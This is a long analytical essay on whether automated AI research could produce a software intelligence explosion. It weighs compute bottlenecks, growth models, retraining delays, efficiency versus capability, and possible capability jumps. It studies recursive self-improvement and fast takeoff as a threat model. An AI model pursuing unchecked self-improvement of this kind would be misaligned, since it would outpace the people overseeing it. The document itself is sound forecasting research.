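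Researchers can also use small models to predict how well a large one will perform. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. But OpenAI trained those models with the same method as GPT-4, and Yang's team kept the same basic design when it increased the width. A new design may improve at a different rate as it grows, so researchers need to know how its advantage changes with size.

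### Gains that grow with scale

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of about 20,000 in nine years. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) tried to find the sources of these gains, using a figure of 22,000 for 2012 to 2023. It replaced modern components of a small transformer with older ones, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the modern components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

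The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains gave a predicted 21.7-fold gain over an LSTM, the design that many language models used before the transformer, but the measured gain was only 7.9-fold. Including published estimates for mixtures of experts, better data and better ways of dividing text into tokens still left the total below 100-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. They extended the trend to a typical notable model of 2023, which took about 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP to train, and estimated a factor of roughly 350.

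A small difference in the rate of improvement can have this effect. Suppose the avoidable part of the loss falls as C<sup>−0.08</sup> for an old design and as C<sup>−0.10</sup> for a new one, where C is training compute. If the two do equally well in a small run, a comparison at that size gives no reason to switch. But in larger runs the old design needs more compute than the new one to reach the same loss, and the ratio grows as C<sup>0.2</sup>, where C is the old design's compute. The ratio is about 4 when the old design's run is a thousand times as large as the small one, and about 16 when it is a million times as large.

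In Gundlach's analysis, the transformer accounts for 72 per cent of the gains at 2023 scale, measured logarithmically, and a better division of compute between parameters and text accounts for most of the rest. Ho's team had credited the transformer with about 20 per cent. Gundlach's total gain is 3,360-fold, about a sixth of the earlier estimate. The difference may come from better data or from improvements that Gundlach's team did not test.

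Small experiments should still be a good guide to most individual changes, including many of the kind that Karpathy's agent looks for. A modern transformer and one without several improvements made since 2017 got better at almost the same rate when they were made larger. But small experiments are a poor guide to the rare design changes that matter most.

The estimate of 350 is also uncertain. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, so the team extrapolated a very long way, and a slightly different slope for the LSTM would change the estimate a lot. Few people have studied how best to train large LSTMs, so better training settings might narrow the gap.

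There is also some evidence of faster progress at small scale. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's standard by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so this gain is separate from the one made by switching from LSTMs to transformers, and developers didn't need a larger model to get it.

If the largest gains do depend on scale, a fixed cluster could limit self-improvement. As an extreme case, Cunningham and colleagues suppose that capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability, but raising it further has no effect until T grows. They also suggest that an AI that had to improve itself on fixed hardware might find methods that work well at that scale. Developers may have found methods that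 favour large runs because they expected to have more compute every year, and the AI would have more reason to look for methods suited to the hardware it had.

### Gains that shrink or mislead

The scaling laws that Kaplan's team published in 2020 are an example of a small-scale result that failed at larger scale. The team trained mostly small models, did not count the parameters that turn tokens into numbers, and used the same initial period of low learning rates for every run. These choices led it to recommend too many parameters and too little text. Following this advice wasted little compute in small runs, so the error was not clear from the experiments. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a developer who followed it at 2023 scale would have needed 3.7 times as much compute as one who followed Hoffmann's later rule. It is unclear how many developers followed the Kaplan team's advice.

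The benefit of a new training method can also shrink as models get larger. In 2025 Kaiyue Wen and colleagues at Stanford compared several proposed replacements for AdamW, the usual method for updating a model's parameters during training. The best ones trained a 100-million-parameter model about 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW. For a 1.2-billion-parameter model, the speedup was only about 1.1 times.

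Testing at several sizes helps with both problems because researchers can see whether an advantage grows or shrinks with model size. It uses more compute than a single small test but much less than a full run. It works less well for abilities that small models lack. If a change is meant to make an agent better at a week of independent research, researchers learn little by testing it on a model that can't finish an hour of such work.

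### When compute limits research

Even if small tests are useful, researchers need some larger ones, and a company has only so many chips. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) name this limit on chips and the time needed for retraining as the two major obstacles to a software intelligence explosion, in which better software alone keeps accelerating AI progress on fixed hardware. If every idea needs one large experiment and a company has enough chips for ten a month, a million automated researchers will still test only ten ideas a month. Adding researchers will keep helping if they can replace large experiments with careful analysis and many small ones.

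Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, written σ. An elasticity of zero means that research needs labour and compute in fixed proportions. Higher values mean that one can more easily make up for a shortage of the other. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson uses a standard formula for this:

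Y = [αK<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − α)L<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>, where σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

Y is the speed of software progress, K is compute and L is research labour, all equal to 1 today. The weight α measures how much compute matters today. The table shows how many times faster progress becomes as labour grows, with compute fixed and both inputs weighted equally.

| Elasticity σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
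|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | no limit |

If the elasticity is below 1, adding researchers or making them cleverer can raise output only up to a ceiling. The rows differ little with ten times the labour but by a factor of more than 100 with a thousand times, so the elasticity matters most after AI has replaced human researchers in large numbers. Epoch AI used an estimate of about 0.7 from American manufacturing to argue that software-driven acceleration might soon die down.

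### Estimating the elasticity from four companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ for AI research itself. They reasoned that a company will use more compute per employee when compute gets cheaper relative to wages, and that the strength of this response reveals the elasticity. Their basic equation is

ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + constant,

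where K is research compute, H is the number of employees, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. They collected 27 yearly observations for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Wages came from financial statements where possible and otherwise from sources such as job advertisements, and compute prices came from the cost of renting chips.

This gave an elasticity of 2.58, which implies that labour can replace compute quite easily. Compute had become much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies had responded by using far more of it per employee.

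Whitfill and Wu then supposed that research needs experiments close to the size of the company's largest models. They replaced research compute, K, with the number of near-frontier experiments, xK/T, where T is the compute used to train that year's models and x allows for learning from smaller runs. If an experiment with a thousandth of the compute is just as informative, x is 1,000. Their new estimate of the elasticity of substitution between researchers and experiments was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so extra researchers would achieve almost nothing without extra experiments.

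Frontier models grew so quickly that the price of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, even though each FLOP became cheaper. AI companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that they couldn't easily use more labour instead.

If researchers can learn about frontier models from models x times smaller, a fixed x does not change the estimated elasticity, even if x is very large. More efficient algorithms don't increase the number of near-frontier experiments either, because they let the frontier model advance as far as the experiments do. On fixed hardware with a fixed division of compute, the number of these experiments rises only if x rises. Researchers can therefore escape this bottleneck only by getting steadily better at learning from small models, even if they can already learn from models a thousand times smaller than the frontier.

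Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and only 10 per cent to final training runs. An error in the ratio would change the elasticity only if the true ratio varied over time. Such variation would be especially damaging to the second estimate, because assuming a constant ratio there means assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed.

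The higher estimate also depends on how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used another method, it fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the result as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, which implies a ceiling. With equal weights, that ceiling would be about 300 times the present speed, too high to matter early on. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

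### Davidson's case against a tight bottleneck

Davidson argues in the Forethought note that estimates from the rest of the economy overstate how much compute would limit progress. Most of them cover only a year or so, and in that time a factory can't do much with extra workers until it gets more machines. Over longer periods, firms find new ways of working that suit the inputs they have. Automated researchers might reorganise their work in days. The studies also usually cover changes of about a factor of two in the ratio of labour to capital, while automation could multiply research labour by thousands. This difference is a good reason to distrust the formula, but for such large changes the formula could be too optimistic as well as too pessimistic.

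He also points out that the economic studies count workers without allowing for smarter or faster ones. The median guess among eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. A better researcher can choose more informative experiments and stop bad ones early. But eight guesses are weak evidence, and even an excellent researcher has to wait for the results of unavoidable experiments.

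Davidson's most important reply is that experiments need less compute as algorithms improve. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. He rejects the idea that only near-frontier experiments count, because the number of such experiments the world could run fell over the previous ten years without slowing algorithmic progress.

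This history is weaker support than it looks. While near-frontier experiments became scarcer, companies hired many more researchers and trained much larger models. The additional researchers could have hidden any slowdown caused by having fewer experiments. And if Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of the measured progress came from running a few old ideas at larger scale, which a company with fixed hardware couldn't repeat. Experiments at an old level of capability take less compute, but they are useful only if they still predict what will happen at the new level.

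Davidson thinks a ceiling below 10 times the current speed is implausible, because abundant labour could do so much to improve experiments and optimise every part of the software. He therefore thinks σ is probably between 0.83 and 1. But the ceiling also depends on α, which sets the relative weights of labour and compute. Davidson sets it at one half and treats it as less important. With σ at 0.83 and equal weights, the ceiling is 32 times the current speed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If compute's weight is therefore two-thirds, the ceiling falls to about 8. If its weight is one-third, the ceiling rises to 243. A modest error in the weights can matter as much as an error in σ.

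Davidson's remaining argument is that AI can improve in several ways, and only one of them has to avoid the bottleneck. Better scaffolds, for example, need no large training runs. This makes an early acceleration more plausible, though it may not last if each method that needs little compute soon stops producing gains. Davidson gives only a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software could increase effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

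Companies could measure the bottleneck much more directly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and comparing their progress, using AI agents for the labour to keep the cost down. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. Companies could also publish how much each improvement, including those they abandoned, helped at every model size they tested.

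## How size enters the mathematics of accelerating progress

When a developer finds a way to do the same work with a smaller model, or one that needs less computation, the same chips can run more AI researchers, which can look for further reductions in computation. But these reductions get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Growth models combine these two effects to predict whether progress speeds up or slows down.

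Most recent models of this loop adapt one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain technological progress in general. In Ord's notation, its central equation is

dA/dt = δL<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>1−β</sup>.

Here A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for one researcher's productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent β, which is positive, measures how much harder new ideas become to find. With a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate of A is proportional to A<sup>−β</sup>, so it falls as technology improves.

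If AI does the research, better technology also supplies more labour. Let A now stand for the AI's efficiency, meaning how much research it does with a given amount of compute, and let C be the compute available. Then L = CA, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = δC<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>1+λ−β</sup>.

With fixed compute, the growth rate is now proportional to A<sup>λ−β</sup>. If λ is greater than β, every improvement raises the growth rate. If they are equal, growth stays exponential, and if λ is smaller, growth slows. With λ at 0.8 and β at 0.6, a 32-fold gain in efficiency doubles the growth rate, because 32<sup>0.2</sup> = 2.

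Model size enters the equation through A. Halving a model's active parameters without losing ability roughly doubles the number of copies that can run, and so doubles A. Ord points out that this is an explosion of labour rather than intelligence, since each copy could remain exactly as clever as the first. He considers the equation something of a lower bound, because an AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

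### A numerical case

Eth and Davidson illustrate the condition with a simple example. At first the hardware can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the AI's efficiency, after which the same hardware can run two AIs. Each further doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last in one version of the example, and three times as many in the other.

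| AIs at work | Papers needed, growing 1.5-fold | Months | Papers needed, growing threefold | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 1.1 | 18 | 4.5 |
| 8 | 6.75 | 0.8 | 54 | 6.75 |

When the number of papers grows 1.5-fold from one doubling to the next, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. If the first takes 2 months, the total time approaches 2/(1 − 0.75) = 8 months, so the curve has a vertical asymptote there. When the number grows threefold, each doubling takes 1.5 times as long as the last and progress slows. When the number doubles each time, growth is exactly exponential.

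Eth and Davidson summarise the condition with a number r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. In the equation above, r is λ/β. Progress accelerates if r is greater than 1. The accelerating example has an r of about 1.7 and the fizzling one about 0.63.

Researchers can estimate r from history by comparing the growth of efficiency with the growth of research effort. The estimates that Eth and Davidson collected include 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) for image recognition. Their own guess for AI software was 1 to 4, partly because efficiency figures miss some gains in ability. Because the historical gains came while researchers were getting more compute every year, Eth and Davidson lowered their guess for fixed hardware to between 0.5 and 2, a range compatible with either outcome.

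Progress that eventually fizzles out could still be fast for a while. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year.

No one in this debate seems to expect AI to become infinitely capable. An asymptote is a sign that the equation must stop describing reality before the date when it goes to infinity, perhaps because software hits the limit of what the hardware allows. Until then, the equation might describe much of the rise in capability well.

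### Why an asymptote needs ever shorter generations

The equation assumes that every small improvement immediately speeds up the search for the next one. In practice, developers have to finish an improvement, test it and often train a new model before they benefit. Ord compares this to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker from 30 metres away. The volume rises in steps about a tenth of a second apart, because the sound has to cross the gap each time.

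He therefore models progress as a series of separate generations. If T<sub>n</sub> is the length of generation n, the growth curve has a vertical asymptote only if

T<sub>1</sub> + T<sub>2</sub> + T<sub>3</sub> + …

adds up to a finite time. If each generation takes half as long as the last, the sum is finite. If every generation takes at least a week, only about 52 can fit into a year. Each one adds a finite amount, so the total is finite too, no matter how large the improvements are.

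The size of each improvement matters little to this result. Ord proves that when the generations fit into a finite time, an asymptote requires only that the improvements add up without limit, so each can be smaller than the last. If generation n takes 1/n<sup>1.01</sup> months and adds 1/n to A, there is an asymptote. If it takes 1/n months and multiplies A by 2<sup>A</sup>, there is no asymptote, even though A grows extremely fast.

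Growth can still be extremely fast without an asymptote. Suppose that in Eth and Davidson's accelerating example each generation doubles efficiency but none can take less than a month. The first three doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months as before, and every later one takes a month. Efficiency then reaches about 1,000 times its original level after a year, instead of becoming infinite after 8 months. Ord warns that making AI research just ten times faster would bring a decade's progress every year, even if it never accelerated again.

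Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. The length of a generation depends on what the AI is changing. Replacing the lithography machines that print chips could take decades, improving pretraining takes months, and rewriting a scaffold may take only seconds. But the quick changes affect only a small part of the system, so their gains will probably run out unless the model also improves.

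The hardware version of the argument has the same difficulty. In 1985 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff imagined AIs taking over the work of making computers faster. If the first doubling of computer speed took two years, the AIs would then think twice as fast and finish the next doubling in one year, the one after that in half a year, and so on. Computer speed would grow without limit as the four-year mark approached. However, a factory can't produce new chips in a few hours just because the AIs designing them think faster.

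Eth and Davidson suggest that developers could keep shortening training by using some of their efficiency gains for speed. After a 30-fold gain, they could train in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left for a more capable model. If they repeated this indefinitely, training time would approach zero. Ord expects training time to reach a minimum instead, consistent with the earlier evidence that training steps must run in order and chips need time to communicate.

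Ord describes a plausible course for such an explosion. Progress first grows exponentially at the speed of human research, then accelerates as AI shortens the generations. Once the generations can't get any shorter, progress becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, and finally levels off. Monthly growth rates of 10, 20 and then 30 per cent would show acceleration but would not be evidence of an asymptote. To find out how much room for acceleration is left, Ord proposes that companies report how long their pretraining and reinforcement-learning generations take.

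### How much retraining slows the loop

In a note for Forethought, Tom Davidson estimates how much the need to train new models would slow an acceleration. He starts from a growth model in which improvements take effect at once. Under his median assumptions, software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles, which corresponds to a λ − β of about 0.2 in the notation above.

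He then adds a training run at the end of each round of research. Doubling the overall pace now requires halving both the research time and the training time. Five doublings of software halve the research time. A sixth lets developers train an equally capable model with half the arithmetic, and so in half the time. Doubling the pace therefore takes six doublings of software instead of five, or 20 per cent more. In an extreme scenario where one doubling would have been enough, retraining raises the number to two.

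Davidson also built a spreadsheet model that gives a much larger delay. It starts when AI has just become able to do all AI research and software is already improving about ten times as fast as in 2025. With a first training run of 100 days, the time to the asymptote rises from 5 months to 16 months.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Months without retraining | Months with a 100-day first run | Months with a 30-day first run |
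|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

One calculation counts doublings of software, and the other counts months. The calculation that goes from five doublings to six assumes that AI takes over research gradually and that developers shorten their training runs along the way, so training is already short by the time progress is ten times as fast. The spreadsheet combines the faster progress with a training run as long as those of 2025, as might happen if the automation came as a surprise. Starting with a 30-day run reduces the delay from about threefold to twofold.

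Another part of the delay probably comes from how the spreadsheet divides the compute. All of it goes to research when there is no retraining, but retraining takes half. If halving the research compute halves the speed of progress, this division alone turns 5 months into about 10.

Neither version includes a minimum training time, which matters most in the fastest scenarios. The earlier rough estimate of the shortest efficient run for an ordinary model with 700 billion parameters was a week. If developers use every sixth doubling to halve training time, cutting a 100-day run to a week takes about 23 doublings, or an eight-million-fold improvement in software, and software may well reach its own limits before then. In the extreme scenario, where developers halve training time after every second doubling, they reach a week after only about a 200-fold improvement.

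### Whether many small copies can replace a more capable model

All these mathematical models treat AI labour as compute multiplied by efficiency, which implies that enough copies of a weak AI can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, thinks this is implausible for research, since it would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

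Tadepalli divides research into many tasks, of which AI can do a share α and people have to do the rest. He calls this share capability. Efficiency is how much work a unit of compute does on the tasks that AI can do. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below 1, so a great deal of one can't fully make up for a shortage of another. If L is the number of human researchers, even unlimited copies of the AI can't raise research above

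L / (1 − α)<sup>1/(1−σ)</sup>.

The table gives this ceiling as a multiple of what the human researchers could do alone.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Ceiling with σ = 0 | Ceiling with σ = 0.5 | Ceiling with σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 per cent | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 50 per cent | 2 | 4 | 5.9 |
| 90 per cent | 10 | 100 | 366 |
| 99 per cent | 100 | 10,000 | about 134,000 |

Greater capability without greater efficiency has a different limit. If the AI can do more tasks but compute is fixed, the same AI labour is spread over more work. If that labour is equivalent to X human researchers, total research can never exceed L + X.

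These limits help with the choice between a small model and a large one. With σ at 0.5, Tadepalli's formula for total research is

R = 1 / [α<sup>2</sup>/X + (1 − α)<sup>2</sup>/L],

as long as α is no more than X/(L + X). Above that point R is simply L + X, because people also work on tasks that AI could do.

Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to run 100,000 copies of a small model that can do half the research tasks. The same chips could instead run 10,000 copies of a model ten times as large that can do 70 per cent of them. Suppose each copy is as productive as one person on the tasks it can do. The company would then do as much research as about 3,960 people with the small model, or about 7,190 with the large one. Doubling the number of small copies would add only about 0.5 per cent, because the tasks left to people already limit the total.

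With a twentieth of the chips, the company would do better with the small model. It could run 5,000 small copies, for a total of about 3,330, or 500 large ones, for a total of 1,500. The numbers are invented, and Tadepalli doesn't model the choice of size. But the example suggests that small models are most useful for self-improvement when compute is scarce, and that a company with tens of thousands of copies may gain more from a model that can do new kinds of work.

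### Tadepalli's estimates

In this model, a software intelligence explosion requires improvement in both efficiency and capability. Each doubling of cumulative research must more than double both the AI's efficiency and the ceiling set by the tasks left to people. Tadepalli calls the number of doublings per doubling of research the efficiency returns and the capability returns, respectively, so both must exceed 1.

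He estimates the efficiency returns by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort. Efficiency has grown at about 0.92 a year and the staff of leading AI companies at about 0.86, which gives returns of 1.07. All his rates are continuous, so 0.92 means growth by a factor of e<sup>0.92</sup>, or about 2.5, in a year.

He measures capability by METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46 per cent of this growth to software. He uses the spread of human working time over METR's tasks to calculate that each doubling lets AI do about 60 per cent of the remaining work. With σ at 0.61, the capability returns are 3.45.

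Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the ranges he considered consistent with the published evidence. In 95 per cent of them, the efficiency returns were between 0.45 and 2.52 and the capability returns between 0.60 and 8.22. The median capability return, 2.01, was lower than his main estimate because that estimate uses fairly favourable values from some of the ranges. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of the simulations. He stresses that the inputs are too uncertain for this figure to be treated as the probability of an explosion.

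Returns to efficiency were lower than returns to capability in 80 per cent of the simulations, so Tadepalli concludes that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck. But the evidence on capability is thin. His figure for how work is spread over long tasks relies on just 15 tasks, which took people between four and 18.5 hours. When he included tasks longer than one hour, the figure fell from 1.31 to 0.52, which would reduce the capability returns from 3.45 to about 1.4. METR's tasks also have a clear scope and automatic scoring, which much research lacks.

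The model also leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments. If research depends on near-frontier experiments, as in the less favourable of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates, progress could slow even when both of Tadepalli's conditions hold. The model could also be too pessimistic, because it always leaves some tasks to people. In addition, an AI that became much better than the best human at choosing research directions would count only as more efficient at that task.

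### How fast efficiency is improving

In Tadepalli's simulations, the rate of efficiency improvement accounts for 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, more than all his other inputs together. Published estimates of this rate differ greatly. The table lists the estimates that Tadepalli and Cunningham et al. cite, and the efficiency returns each would imply if research effort grew at the rate Tadepalli uses.

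| What the estimate covers | Yearly improvement | Implied efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|
| Training language models, only gains that don't depend on scale | 1.09-fold | 0.10 |
| Training language models at small scale | 1.5-fold | 0.47 |
| Training language models at frontier scale | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Training image-recognition networks | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Training language models, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
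| Running open models at a fixed score on science questions | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
| All AI software, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.46 |
| All AI software, 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.7 |

The top three rows come from work by Gundlach and colleagues. If the largest gains depend on scale, as their results suggest, an AI confined to a fixed cluster might improve at one of the lower rates, which would be too slow for an explosion. The 700-fold cut in the time needed to match GPT-2 is evidence against this, since it amounts to a gain of about 2.5-fold a year at a fixed, low level of performance.

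The number of copies depends on how efficiently a model runs, but most of these estimates are for training efficiency. The estimate for running open models is the most relevant, but it is inferred from the prices of a small set of models between April 2024 and November 2025. Its 90 per cent range is 1.5- to 6.8-fold.

Raw prices for a fixed level of ability have fallen much faster, by 9- to 900-fold a year depending on the test. These declines are a poor measure of algorithmic progress, because chips have improved, profit margins can change and developers have put more compute into training small models. Tadepalli cites an estimate that 10 to 100 times as much training compute can make a model about 10 times cheaper to run. An AI with a fixed cluster could do this only by training for longer or taking chips from other research.

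The growth rate of research effort is uncertain too. Tadepalli counts only staff, which gives a rate of 0.86 a year. If experimental compute is also an input, the rate is about 1.15, and the efficiency returns fall from 1.07 to 0.80, below the threshold.

### What companies have measured

Companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their research AI does. For its index, Anthropic divides its model development work into 378 kinds of task, weights them by the staff time they take, and uses its own models to rate how far AI has automated each one. In September 2026 the company reported that its model Claude "led" 26 per cent of this work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

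This is a large change in six months, but it doesn't mean that research has become 26 per cent faster, or twice as fast. Under Tadepalli's formula, if Claude could do that 26 per cent entirely by itself, total research would be at most 1.4 to 2.2 times what the staff could do alone. The 26 per cent doesn't include any help Claude may give people with the rest of the work.

The index also allows a rough check on Tadepalli's estimate of capability. If the share of work not led by Claude fell from nearly 100 to 74 per cent in half a year, it shrank at a continuous rate of about 0.6 a year. Tadepalli's time-horizon figures imply a rate of about 2.5. With the lower rate and his other assumptions, the capability returns would be about 0.8, too low for an explosion. Six months of data from one company is weak evidence, and his formula isn't meant for the early stage, when AI can do only short tasks.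 Still, the result is a reason to doubt that capability is safely above the threshold.

Other measurements are harder to interpret. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and a 2026 Anthropic document that gives a figure of roughly 4. Anthropic also reported that its engineers were merging about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Merging more code doesn't necessarily mean making faster progress, and people can easily misjudge how much time a tool saves them.

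Cunningham and colleagues used such reports to estimate whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain an acceleration. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's general score for AI models, on which doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They calculated that sustaining an acceleration requires each extra point to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive, so that doubling efficiency roughly doubles research productivity. They estimated that since coding agents appeared, each point has raised productivity by only 9 per cent, so doubling efficiency raises it by about half.

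They concluded that AI progress was not yet accelerating in a self-sustaining way, but did not rule this out in the near future, because the gain per point had been rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. This indicates how quickly companies are adopting AI for research, but doesn't measure how much faster the research has become.

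The 15 per cent threshold assumes that algorithmic efficiency and research effort each grow threefold a year. If efficiency grows tenfold, the highest estimate in the table, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent and the loop is already strong enough to sustain acceleration. If efficiency grows only 1.5-fold, the threshold rises to about 42 per cent. The available data therefore can't settle whether self-sustaining acceleration has begun, although the middle estimates suggest that it hasn't.

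Even if the loop passed the threshold, the acceleration might be brief. AI is likely to be better at improving some parts of model development than others, especially parts where a computer can quickly check the result. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI reduces the compute needed for one of them by a factor of 100. The total falls only to 50.5 per cent of what it was, so training becomes slightly less than twice as efficient. Further work on the improved process gains almost nothing until people or AI also improve the other.

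## Whether capability jumps at a certain size

The growth models above assume that AI improves smoothly, even when it improves very fast. It might instead improve in jumps, or discontinuities, where progress suddenly goes far beyond the earlier trend. A discontinuity can be measured in years. If a record rises overnight by as much as it would normally have risen in 50 years, the discontinuity is 50 years.

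A jump would matter for takeoff because people judge what the next model will do from the models they already have. Suppose a model with one trillion parameters can barely help with AI research, but one with two trillion can do all of it. The company that trains the larger model would have a system able to improve itself while everyone else was still preparing for something like the smaller one. If ability rises gradually, people can study weaker systems first.

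### How self-improvement could have a threshold

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, illustrates a threshold with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. A splitting uranium atom releases neutrons, which can split more atoms. Let k be the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. Adding uranium raises k gradually, because each neutron has more chances to hit an atom before it escapes. At a k of only 1.0006, the reactor doubled its output every two minutes.

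For an AI, k is the amount of further improvement that each unit of improvement makes possible. If k stays constant and below 1, one unit of improvement eventually leads to a total of

1 + k + k<sup>2</sup> + k<sup>3</sup> + … = 1/(1 − k).

The total is 2 when k is 0.5, 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. It has no limit when k is 1 or more, so a small change in the AI can make a very large difference to the total.

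This fits Yudkowsky's view that self-improvement will either die out or explode. He thinks extra hardware alone might push an AI from the first outcome to the second. In his example, an incautious group has a system that can already improve itself a little, gets excited by the early results and runs it on a hundred thousand times as much computing power.

The formula also suggests there could be some warning. An AI with a k of 0.9 would already turn each improvement into ten, which its developers would probably notice. Fermi saw similar signs. Each time his team pulled a control rod a little further out of the reactor, the neutron level rose and then settled at a higher value, until he correctly predicted that the next pull would make it keep rising. But if k went from 0.5 to 1.1 in a single training run, developers would have no such intermediate steps to observe.

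Yudkowsky roughly guesses that an intelligence explosion needs an AI much more capable than an improved optimising compiler, but significantly less capable than a von Neumann who thinks very fast and can work on many things at once. He doesn't say how large such an AI would have to be. He also considers it pointless to predict AI from hardware trends alone, because better algorithms change what a given amount of hardware can do. If he is right, no fixed number of parameters marks the threshold.

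### Humans and chimpanzees

Human evolution is the best-known example of a jump in general ability. Yudkowsky estimates that human brains are about four times as large as chimpanzee brains, and most measurements give a factor between three and four. The difference in what the two species have achieved is far greater, since humans have built cities and landed on the Moon.

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, notes that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and again from chimpanzees to humans, but that the second step changed much more. The essay suggests that language models might develop in the same way. GPT-3 had about a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2, and most increases of that kind might bring modest gains before one brings an enormous gain.

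The transition from chimpanzee-like ancestors to modern people took about seven million years, out of roughly 500 million years of animal evolution. The same fraction of AI's history since 1955 is about one year. The essay calls its own comparison very forced, since evolution and AI research need not move at the same relative speed.

Yudkowsky attributes most of the difference in intelligence between early hominids and humans to better algorithms in the brain rather than to its size. If enlarging an early hominid's brain fourfold had been enough, he argues, evolution would probably have produced humans much sooner, because organs can change size quickly under strong selection. Comparisons among humans and their relatives also suggest that size matters less than other factors. Brain size correlates with IQ at only about 0.3, and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern people.

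Better algorithms seem to have made larger brains more worthwhile. The human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy, yet our ancestors' brains grew. If those brains had become more efficient and extra thinking had been of little use, they should have shrunk to save energy. Economists call a similar effect the Jevons paradox, in which more efficient lamps lead people to use so much more light that they spend more on lighting overall. A better learning method might likewise encourage developers to build larger models, as the transformer did.

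Another explanation of the gap between humans and chimpanzees is culture. People can talk and write, so each generation starts with much of what earlier ones learned, and there are far more people than chimpanzees. A person starting from nothing, alone, would not discover electricity. If the ability to accumulate knowledge explains the gap, humans crossed that threshold once, and an AI with a larger or better brain than ours would not necessarily gain a comparable advantage.

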